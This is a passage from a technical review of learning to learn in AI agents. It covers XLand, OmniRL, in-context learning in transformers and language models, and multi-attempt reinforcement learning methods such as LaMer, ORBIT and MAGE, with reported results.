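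AdA therefore supports the original claim, since nobody wrote its learning procedure. But memory, varied tasks and reward were not enough by themselves to produce a strong one in this world. The plain recurrent agent had all three, as well as a curriculum, and still fell short.

### How new the test tasks were

The 1,000 test tasks had new landscapes and new combinations of goal and rules, but came from the same generator as the training tasks. The hand-designed tasks were less typical. In one called Don't Peek, the goal is already met at the start and stops being met if the agent looks at any object, so the best policy is to keep looking at the sky. But these tasks still used XLand's usual shapes, colours and kinds of rule. AdA had to find out which rules applied, but it had already learned in training what XLand's rules were like.

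AdA's failures show how much it relied on that background. In Spacer Tool, two objects have to come close together, but the agent destroys them if it lifts or touches them, so it has to push them with a third object. People solved this task but AdA didn't, probably because its training tasks almost never required a tool. Putting a person's successful attempt into AdA's memory didn't help. The further-trained copy failed too, so the problem wasn't limited to inner learning.

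A demonstration helped when AdA already had the necessary skill. In a task with a yellow cube to the right and a black one to the left, AdA tended to go to the black cube even when its goal was the yellow one. After a person demonstrated the task, it went to the yellow cube on its next attempt. When a demonstrated solution involved three or more rules, AdA usually remembered only some of the rules and went back to experimenting.

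XLand's rules also stay the same throughout a lifetime. Run and Ding argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) that success on held-out tasks doesn't show whether an agent can recover when the task changes partway through and its memories become misleading. The robot hand was tested for this kind of recovery when its physics changed. AdA's tests included no such change, for example a rule that stops working after the fourth attempt.

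### Open versions of XLand

DeepMind didn't release XLand, so other researchers built a flat grid-world with similar goals and rules. In *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues provided sets of a million or more tasks and trained a simple recurrent RL² agent on them. The agent remained far from optimal over 25 attempts, even after one trillion steps of experience on the most varied set, ten times as many steps as AdA had. When the researchers left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those types, even in the simplest set of tasks.

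Billions of steps and a million tasks are therefore not enough without a network and training method that can use them. AdA's ablations suggest that attention and a curriculum would have helped the grid-world agent. But the two agents aren't directly comparable, because the grid-world hides the goal as well as the rules.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, tried a different outer method on the same grid-world. They recorded the complete learning histories of ordinary agents on 28,876 tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the next action in them. This method, called algorithm distillation, should teach the transformer to improve as the recorded agents did. On new tasks from a simpler dataset, its average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts, whereas the recorded agents had finished at about 0.9. With the main dataset, the transformer did poorly on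 tasks with many rules, even ones it had trained on. Algorithm distillation is also weaker evidence that learning to learn emerges on its own, because the training data already contain examples of agents learning.

### From recognising tasks to learning them

The smallest pool in AdA's scaling comparison held 200 million tasks, so the comparison can't show how many are needed before inner learning appears. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, looked for that point with much simpler tasks. They generated random Markov decision processes in which the most valuable states are very hard to reach by chance. They trained their model, OmniRL, to predict the best action at each step, using correct answers from a program with access to the task's definition. This training method resembles Ortega and colleagues'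 Thompson-sampling template.

Each training run used 128,000 sequences, but the number of tasks they came from varied. The gain in the table is the percentage by which the model's prediction error fell as it read more of a sequence.

| Training tasks | Best gain, training tasks | Best gain, new tasks | Steps to reach 80%, training tasks | Steps to reach 80%, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
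| 100 | over 81% | 18% | 880 | never |
| 1,000 | over 65% | 38% | not reached | never |
| 10,000 | 87% | 84% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | 85% | 85% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

With 100 tasks, the model apparently memorised them all and used its context only to recognise which one it was in. It recognised them quickly but had learned little that helped with a new task. With 10,000 or more tasks, memorising became impractical, and the model learned new tasks nearly as well as old ones. *Context and Diversity Matter* makes the same distinction between recognising an environment and learning it, for models that predict how an environment will behave.

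More variety also made the model slower. A model trained on 128,000 tasks needed about six times as many steps to reach 80% on its training tasks as one trained on 100. This makes sense in Bayesian terms, since an agent that considers more possibilities needs more evidence to choose between them. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that short tests can make a more general learner look worse than it is.

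Increasing the number of training tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 barely changed the gain on new tasks, but the kind of task made a large difference. The researchers trained a second model with an older generator, Garnet, whose valuable states are easier to reach. On the harder generator's tasks with 64 states, the Garnet model scored 47% of the best possible result, compared with 91% for OmniRL. On three versions of a pendulum-balancing task that came from neither generator, OmniRL scored between 73% and 92% and the Garnet model scored zero. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between adding tasks to an environment with fixed rules and widening the environment itself.

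OmniRL's inner learning was fast, but not always better than a standard algorithm. On the 64-state tasks, it reached 91% in about 7,700 steps, while Q-learning with an exploration bonus reached 84% after 1.1 million steps. On a slippery version of Frozen Lake, Q-learning eventually scored 96%, while OmniRL levelled off at 80%. In unfamiliar tasks like this one, OmniRL also needed the researchers to adjust the rewards to suit it.

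### Several kinds of world at once

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained one transformer on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. Like OmniRL, it was trained to predict an expert's actions. With its weights frozen and no initial context, the model improved over successive attempts in most domains. In four of them, it nearly matched the expert on its first attempt, which suggests that it mostly recognised those training tasks.

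On held-out tasks in four domains, the model reached 78% to 102% of an expert's performance, but only after receiving examples of the expert doing the task. Those scores measure learning from demonstrations, which is easier than AdA's trial and error because the expert has already done the exploring.

Researchers now also generate large numbers of training environments for language models. *InternBootcamp* (Li et al., 2025) found that training on more tasks improved reasoning, and *Endless Terminals* (2026) attributes its gains on command-line tasks to the supply of environments. Both measure performance after training, which could improve without any inner learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) comes closer to AdA, because it trains a language model over several attempts at each game and then tests it on different games.

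## Language models that learn from examples in their prompt

Most of the agents described so far learned from reward and had to act to find out which task they faced. Language models can learn within a task after a simpler kind of training. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads text that people wrote and predicts each token from the ones before it. A user can then put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model often completes the next example correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay fixed while this happens, so every new prompt is in effect a frozen-weights test.

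### Text as a task distribution

Suppose a document contains the lines "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", followed by "Kenya:". The next word is probably "Nairobi". If the earlier lines had been "France: euro" and "Japan: yen", it would probably be "shilling". The list has no label, but the earlier lines show whether it gives capitals or currencies. The list is like a lifetime with a hidden task, and the context window acts as memory. Training on such text pushes the model towards a mixture over the possible tasks, for the same reason as in the coin example.

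Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described pretraining as an outer loop and adaptation to the prompt as an inner loop. They considered this structure most similar to RL², and suggested that predicting enough text offers a "natural" broad distribution of tasks. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens, which usually fit 10 to 100 examples. It answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly without examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger models often benefited more from examples.

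The answer to one trivia question rarely helps with the next, so the examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer to give. This is a modest form of inner learning, and researchers disagree about whether language models can do more.

In RL², the experimenter clears the memory between tasks. GPT-3's training had no such reset within a context window. To save computation, OpenAI packed several short documents into one window with only a marker between them, so the model had to learn that the text before a marker was irrelevant to the text after it.

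### Rare items that appear in clusters

Most words mean much the same in every document, so a model could store their meanings in its weights and make little use of the context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar situation in a simpler setting, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence showed eight images with their labels, then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for a matching image in the sequence.

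To test in-context learning, the researchers showed four drawings of each of two new characters, then another drawing of one of them. They randomly labeled one character 0 and the other 1, so the correct label could be learned only from the examples. To test what the weights had stored, they used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the character shown last did not appear in the examples.

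In-context learning became stronger when the training data were bursty, meaning that items appeared in clusters. A minor figure's name, for example, may appear often in one chapter of a novel and nowhere else. In the bursty sequences, the final character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network couldn't rely on giving the most common label.

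The data also had to contain many rare characters. In-context learning improved as their number rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping images. It improved further when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout any given sequence. To the researchers' surprise, using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one also helped. The variation made the task harder, but it hindered memorising labels more than looking them up in the sequence. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a 2026 paper, summarises later work as showing that without rare items, burstiness and variation within classes, in-context learning appears much later or not at all.

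Most of these changes weakened the network's memory for labels, but language models can both recall what they memorised in training and learn from context. Chan and colleagues obtained both abilities by making some characters much more common than others, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank^α. At α = 0, all 12,800 characters were equally common and the network relied on the context alone. At α = 1, the ten most common characters accounted for about 29% of draws, and the network memorised those but could still learn new ones from context. In-context learning declined when the skew was stronger. At α = 2, the top ten would account for 94% of draws, so looking up a rare character in the context would seldom help. Word frequencies in natural languages have an α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

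A plain recurrent network and an LSTM, each the same size as the transformer, never rose above chance at in-context learning, even after a search over training settings. Recurrent networks can learn in context on other tasks, since LSTMs had already learned new quadratic functions, bandits and coins. But predicting a coin only requires keeping two counts, while the Omniglot task requires comparing a new image with several earlier images and their labels. A recurrent network has to store those images in its memory, whereas a transformer can look back at each one directly.

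The result also complicates the argument from the two-arm example that an agent has no reason to learn within a task if the task is always the same. The labels in this experiment never changed, so a network could have stored them all. It learned to look them up anyway, apparently because that was quicker than memorising thousands of labels it rarely saw. If so, the network might still memorise them with enough training.

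### How the ability can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network for much longer, mostly for 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Every sequence was bursty, so looking up the label always worked. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

Using more characters, a moderate skew in their frequencies, or a wider network slowed the decline in this ability, but deeper networks didn't solve the problem. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked best. A moderate penalty stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained, which suggests that looking up labels requires smaller weights than memorising them. With a stronger penalty, the decline returned.

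The researchers saw the same fading when they replaced the images with word representations from LLaMA, a family of language models, but they did not test full language models. Text has many rare words and a skewed distribution, both of which delay the fading. GPT-3's training also used weight decay, a related way of keeping weights small. These experiments therefore show only that a falling loss doesn't guarantee that large language models will keep the ability, not that they lose it.

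Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the change in a two-layer transformer. Each sequence had two labelled images of characters and a third to identify. Suppose character A had the label 24 throughout training and character B had 25. The researchers swapped these labels in a test sequence and then showed A again. Early in training, the network answered 25, following the examples in the sequence. Later it answered 24, following the label from its training.

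The network's final strategy was to choose among the labels in the context, using its weights to identify the one that belonged to the image. It reached 98.7% accuracy even when the correct label appeared next to the wrong image. When the correct label was missing from the examples, it did little better than chance, so it hadn't simply memorised the labels.

The two strategies shared the network's second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. At first, the first layer connected each label to the image before it, so the second layer could find the label of an image that matched the new one. Later, the first layer processed each label by itself, and the second layer found the label that the weights associated with the new image.

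This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When the researchers assigned new labels in every sequence, so that the network could succeed only by looking them up, it made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network trained on fixed labels. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when the network had another way to solve the task. Training on tasks that require inner learning encourages it to develop, but those tasks may not be the easiest ones to learn it from.

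Because the strategies compete, Singh and colleagues tried to preserve in-context learning by making matches easier to find. A match is harder to find when the example is a different drawing of the character, so they made the matching example identical to the final image. In-context learning then persisted. The same change also preserved it in a twelve-layer network.

### How many tasks are enough

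When the training set contains a limited number of tasks, a network can also memorise them instead of learning a general method. Suppose each task is a line through the origin, and the network must predict y from x after seeing a few noisy points. The training lines all have a slope of 0 or 1, but the test line has a slope of 0.7. The table shows the slope that two ideal predictors would estimate after seeing points at x = 1 that happen to lie exactly on the test line. The noise has a variance of 0.25.

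| Points seen | Considers only slopes 0 and 1 | Considers all slopes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The narrow predictor assigns more and more probability to the wrong slope, 1, as points are added, because 1 is the closest slope in its training tasks. It is still the best possible predictor for those tasks. The broad predictor starts with a normal distribution of slopes around 0, and its estimate approaches the correct slope.

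In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison with eight inputs instead of one. Each task was a list of eight coefficients w, and each output y was w·x plus noise. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on sequences of 16 examples, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution. The narrow predictor averages the training tasks, weighting each by exp(−Σ(y − w·x)²/2σ²), where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The broad predictor is ridge regression, which estimates w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs so far and y the outputs.

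With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the narrow predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made it more like the narrow predictor when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. In the latter case, it solved new tasks almost as well as possible. Even in the shortest run with 32,768 tasks, each task had appeared in about 3,900 sequences, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

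To test whether under-training explained the result, the researchers trained a smaller transformer four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, much as in-context learning faded in the Omniglot experiments. The training time before this reversal grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks.

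Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold, to about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ for 32. This is modest compared with the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities densely. OmniRL went through a similar change between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. These numbers depend too much on the tasks and networks to give a general threshold, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text.

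The learning is "non-Bayesian", as the title calls it, only with respect to the particular tasks in the training set, since ridge regression is the exact Bayesian method for the wider distribution. The transformer therefore does slightly worse on its training objective than it could, and this shortfall allows it to solve new tasks. Those tasks are new only in their coefficients, because the transformer was trained entirely on linear relationships with the same amount of noise.

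### What a prompt can change

The network trained on coins of every bias estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Suppose a user wants to prompt it to predict a coin that is known to land heads 20% of the time. A prompt of eight tosses with one head gives the right first prediction, 2/10. If the coin then lands heads three times in a row, the prediction rises to 5/13, or 0.38. A prompt of 98 tosses with 19 heads also starts at 0.2, but the same three heads move it only to 23/103, or 0.22. The longer prompt is better because it keeps the prediction closer to the coin's known bias after a chance run of heads.

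In 2025 experiments by Genewein and colleagues, prompts of six carefully chosen lists of numbers made a trained transformer or LSTM optimal for this coin, but no prompt of six ordinary tosses did. The lists worked because they could put the network's memory into a state that six tosses can't produce. Neither kind of prompt worked for the two-coin bag. In theory, a prompt also can't make an ideal predictor do a task unlike anything in its training distribution, so such a task may require changing the weights.

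A successful prompt isn't always evidence of what a network learned in training. Genewein and colleagues searched for prompts made of numbers for a transformer with random weights, and found some that made it predict tosses almost optimally for coins of every bias. Its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond 50 tosses, the length used in the search. The prompts apparently used the random network's existing connections, so pretraining may contribute little to a skill that appears only with such a prompt.

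### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues did not know whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks from its training. They thought the answer varied by task. The model must have learned to translate during pretraining, but it probably learned the meanings of invented words from the prompt. After reading that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a plausible sentence containing "screeghed". Its learning was uneven even on simple rules. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly removed random symbols from words 67% of the time, but it spelled words backwards correctly only 0.4% of the time.

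*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) gave strong early evidence for recognition. Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. A model that learned the task from those labels should have done much worse. The examples still showed which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer, which is enough to identify a familiar task.

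But random labels on familiar tasks can't show whether a model can learn an unfamiliar one. If film reviews are labeled "positive" and "negative", a model can recognize the task and rely on what it already knows, even when the examples are mislabeled. If the labels are "blue" and "green", it has to learn from the examples what each label means. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these two abilities in three families of language models. Recognizing the task gave reasonable results by itself, but the results didn't improve with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn new pairings of inputs and labels appeared as models grew, and it improved with more examples. Results from small models may therefore underestimate how well large models learn from examples.

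Later work suggests that models use both task recognition and task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced them to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier positions. Some heads move the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and others turn it towards the correct label within that set. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tested models with regression, substitution ciphers and very long prompts, and concludes that they can combine stored knowledge with what they infer from the context.

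In Bayesian terms, the difference is one of degree. Identifying one of 64 equally likely tasks takes six bits of information from the examples, and identifying one of 32,768 takes fifteen. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a problem can be new to the inner learning algorithm even though the outer one has trained on many problems of the same kind. For instance, each new regression task has coefficients that weren't in the transformer's training data, but the transformer has trained on thousands of other regressions.

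Less is known about what happens when the kind of task is also new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends the theory to prompts whose instructions never accompanied the intended task in pretraining. Examples can still lead the model to the right task, but only if they outweigh the unfamiliar instruction. If every example has its own instruction, the mismatch can build up, and the model succeeds only if the evidence from the examples grows faster.

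A model may also take in new information without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models encoded new meanings from a prompt in their internal activity but had difficulty applying them. The best closed reasoning models in the study couldn't apply new patterns reliably either. On *CL-bench* (2026), a set of 1,899 realistic tasks that require new knowledge from the prompt, the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is weak evidence of current limits.

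### Prediction without exploration

In-context learning shows that learning to learn can also emerge without reward and without a designer to generate the tasks. But it can't show that training produces exploration, because the model's predictions don't change the training text, and users choose the examples in the prompt.

Suppose a model learns to predict written records of the eleven-armed bandit, in which the eleventh arm reveals the number of the best one. If the players in the records chose at random, the model could learn that a payoff of 0.2 from arm 11 means that arm 2 will pay 5, which is all the knowledge the winning strategy requires. But it would not learn to pull arm 11 first, because its training rewards accurate predictions rather than high payoffs. If the records came from expert players, the model would predict arm 11 as the first choice. It would appear to explore when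 allowed to play, but it would be copying the experts' strategy. Language models often explore poorly when they have to choose for themselves, even though their training text contains many accounts of people exploring well.

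## Language agents trained over repeated attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* that language agents did not explore robustly "without substantial interventions", citing *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024).

Newer models had the same weakness at the start of 2026. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve that had many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. A simple program spread 80% of its queries across the curve and used the rest near the best point so far. On average, it found a point 94% as high as the peak with 36 queries and 97% as high with 48. GPT-5 without its reasoning mode reached 85% with 36 queries and 72% with 48. Reasoning did not fix the problem, and GPT-5 mini did worse with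 it. Models did better when the researchers split the same number of queries among several independent runs. They proved that splitting can't help an optimal searcher, so the gain suggests that models settle too early in single runs.

The names of the options can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested models on a bandit whose three arms gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same regret as UCB. This test was easy because each arm always gave the same reward, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. When the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", the open model OLMo 3.1 pulled the worst arm practically every time in one version of the task. It was reasonable to try "Highest" first, but the model never checked the others. Models explored much more when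 the rewards were negative numbers, perhaps because negative scores usually mean a bad result in the text they were trained on.

The strongest models have since improved on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when connected to the games through ARC Prize's software and 99.9% through OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with an adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

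Memory accounts for part of this improvement. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its context when the context grew long. No frontier model had got past the first level of one game with the official software, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings. Researchers can't tell from these scores how the models learned to explore. To find out, they have to train the same model in different ways and compare the results.

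### Why training on single attempts discourages exploration

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt at a task separately. It rewards an agent for succeeding on the current attempt, but not for a failure that makes the next attempt easier.

Suppose an agent has three attempts at filling in an online form. The usual answer works in 40% of tasks and always fails in the rest. The agent can instead use an attempt to read the manual, which reveals the correct answer but leaves no time to submit it in that attempt. A success is worth 1 and ends the task. Training multiplies the value of a success by γ for each earlier attempt. The table gives the expected value of three strategies.

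| Strategy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the usual answer every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Give the usual answer, then read the manual if it fails | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Read the manual first | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Training on single attempts corresponds to γ = 0. The agent then has no reason to read the manual, even if it remembers that the usual answer has just failed. If training also credits actions for success on later attempts, reading the manual becomes worthwhile, and γ determines whether the agent should read it immediately or only after a failure.

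### LaMer: three attempts with written reflections

Jiang and colleagues call their method LaMer, for "LLM Agent with Meta-RL". They applied it mainly to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion weights. Each lifetime has up to three attempts at one task:

1. The agent attempts the task. If it succeeds, the lifetime ends.
2. After a failure, a prompt asks the model to identify its mistakes and write a better plan.
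3. The agent starts again from the same initial state, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context.
4. During training, each action gets credit for the reward in its own attempt and, discounted by γ, for the rewards in later attempts. A reflection gets credit for the reward in the next attempt.

At test time, the weights stay fixed and only the context changes.

The experiments used three main tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets without getting them stuck. In MineSweeper, it has to uncover every safe square on a board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description.

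They compared LaMer with the untrained model, with Reflexion (which prompts an untrained model to reflect between attempts), and with several kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the strongest of which was GiGPO. GiGPO, which LaMer also uses, favours actions that led to better results than those in other attempts at the same task. For each task, ordinary training used 24 separate attempts, while LaMer used eight lifetimes of three attempts each. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

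| Method | Sokoban, first / within three | MineSweeper, first / within three | Webshop, first / within three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 6.8 / 12.9 | 4.5 / 8.6 | 1.4 / 2.3 |
| Reflexion | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

LaMer's success rate within three attempts is higher than GiGPO's by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11%, 14% and 19%, with the last two swapped.) On the first attempt, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on MineSweeper and Webshop, as one would expect if it gave up some immediate success for information.

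In this comparison, the GiGPO agent had no access to its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same memory as LaMer, its score rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points, respectively. These gaps are a fairer estimate of what training across attempts adds. With Llama 3.1 8B, a different open model, LaMer also beat GiGPO, by 14 points on Sokoban and 23 on MineSweeper.

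### Better informed, or just more varied?

An agent can solve a task within three attempts without learning, because varying its guesses also helps. If an agent had an independent 44.1% chance of success on each attempt at MineSweeper, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 82.5% of the time (1 − 0.559³), which is more than LaMer's 74.4%. This calculation overstates the effect of luck because real tasks differ in difficulty, but the rise in success from one attempt to three is still weak evidence of learning by itself.

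Agents trained with LaMer made more varied attempts than agents with ordinary training. The untrained model's attempts varied even more, but it rarely succeeded, so variety alone isn't enough.

Jiang and colleagues got better evidence by changing what the agent remembers. They trained versions of LaMer that kept only the record of past attempts, only the reflections, or both. The table shows how often each version succeeded within three attempts.

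| What the agent keeps | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

All three versions had the same number of attempts, so the large difference on Sokoban suggests that the agent used the content of the reflections. Wiping a trained agent's memory between attempts, as OpenAI did with the robot hand, would test this more directly. The researchers think reflections work better alone because they are shorter and more focused.

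Memory can help an agent with limited reasoning even when nothing in the task is hidden. The benefit in Sokoban is an example, since the agent can see the whole board. A perfect planner would learn nothing from a failed attempt there, but a small language model may discover a consequence it didn't foresee.

The best value of γ also depended on the task. It was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for MineSweeper, so giving more weight to later attempts does not always help.

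### Harder tasks, new chores and the cost of training

Both kinds of agent did worse when Sokoban had more boxes or MineSweeper had more mines, but LaMer kept its lead. At the hardest settings, it was ahead by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper.

The researchers also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested them on two other kinds. Agents trained with LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for agents given ordinary training. When the agent had to find and place two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. The new chores used the same rooms and commands as the practised ones, and cooling an object is much like heating one, which the agents had practised. LaMer's lead on cleaning, another practised chore, was about as large as its lead on cooling. The benefit of repeated attempts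 therefore carried over to related chores, but it wasn't greater on them than on practised ones.

LaMer trained on the same number of attempts as GiGPO but took about twice as long. The three attempts in a lifetime have to run in order because each depends on the one before. Ordinary training can run all its attempts at once.

### Testing on games the agent never practised

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* describes a simpler method, ORBIT, and a stricter test of generalisation. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a form of blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with hidden habits. They then tested them on two other games, Maze and Mastermind.

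Each lifetime had three attempts, and the reward was the number of successes. The agent's earlier attempts stayed in its context, and it received no prompt to reflect.

Mastermind shows why later attempts can be more successful. The agent had to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, one of 120 possible codes. After each guess, the agent learned how many digits were correct and how many of those were in the right place. It had only three guesses per attempt, but the code stayed the same for all three attempts, so an agent that remembered the feedback effectively had nine guesses.

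The researchers compared ORBIT with ordinary training on the same five games. The table gives the success rate on the third attempt for models with eight billion weights.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Three attempts (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

These figures count only successes on the third attempt, so they don't rise merely because the agent had more chances. ORBIT improved with each attempt on both games, while the agent with ordinary training levelled off or got worse.

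ORBIT's advantage may come more from using information than from looking for it. On its second attempt at a maze, after failing the first, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new squares. Ordinary training raised this to 4.1, and ORBIT raised it to 4.7. Most of the increase therefore did not require crediting one attempt for success in later ones. The number of new squares is only a rough measure of exploration, since some squares reveal more than others.

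Larger models gained most on the third attempt and little on the first. The version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much larger model from late 2025, across the two games. To compare sizes, the researchers used the point in each training run that scored best on the same test games, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. The context window also limited lifetimes to three attempts. Two test games are too few to show how widely the skill transfers.

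### MAGE: rewarding improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the reward. LaMer and ORBIT reward success on any attempt, while MAGE rewards the improvement from one attempt to the next. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards for three attempts, the improvements add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

Without discounting, only the last attempt counts, so an early failure does no harm if it leads to a better final attempt. MAGE discounts later improvements, so early success still has some value.

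MAGE also uses Qwen3-4B with three attempts per lifetime in training, and its memory between attempts consists of written reflections. The researchers trained it on single-player tasks, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. In the two-player games, it faced several opponents with different habits and had to work out from experience which kind it was playing. The table gives success rates at the end of testing, which sometimes allowed more attempts than training did.

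| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Webshop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

MAGE was the best or joint best on every task. In these experiments, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban, Webshop and Kuhn poker, although Jiang and colleagues had found a clear advantage for LaMer on the first two. The groups used different settings, for example letting MAGE's agents reason at length before acting but switching off the model's thinking mode in LaMer's main experiments. The ranking of these methods may depend on such details, as Ni and colleagues found for older recurrent agents.

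A comparison in MAGE has the same problem. When MAGE replaced its reward with one like LaMer's, success on Webshop rose by less than one percentage point across attempts. In LaMer's experiments, success rose by 21 points with that kind of reward.

On held-out versions of Webshop, MAGE succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for GiGPO. On Sokoban with three boxes instead of two, it solved 46.1% of the puzzles. Against a stronger tic-tac-toe search program than those in training, it drew 81.2% of games on the first attempt and learned to draw all of them. The tic-tac-toe result is weaker evidence that MAGE adapts to its opponents, because a perfect player can avoid losing without knowing anything about its opponent.

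Training against varied opponents mattered more. An agent trained against only one opponent did slightly better than MAGE against that opponent, but took longer to reach a perfect record against the stronger program. Similarly, networks trained on linked or independent bandits had done best on the kind of task they had practised.

### Learning steps written out as text

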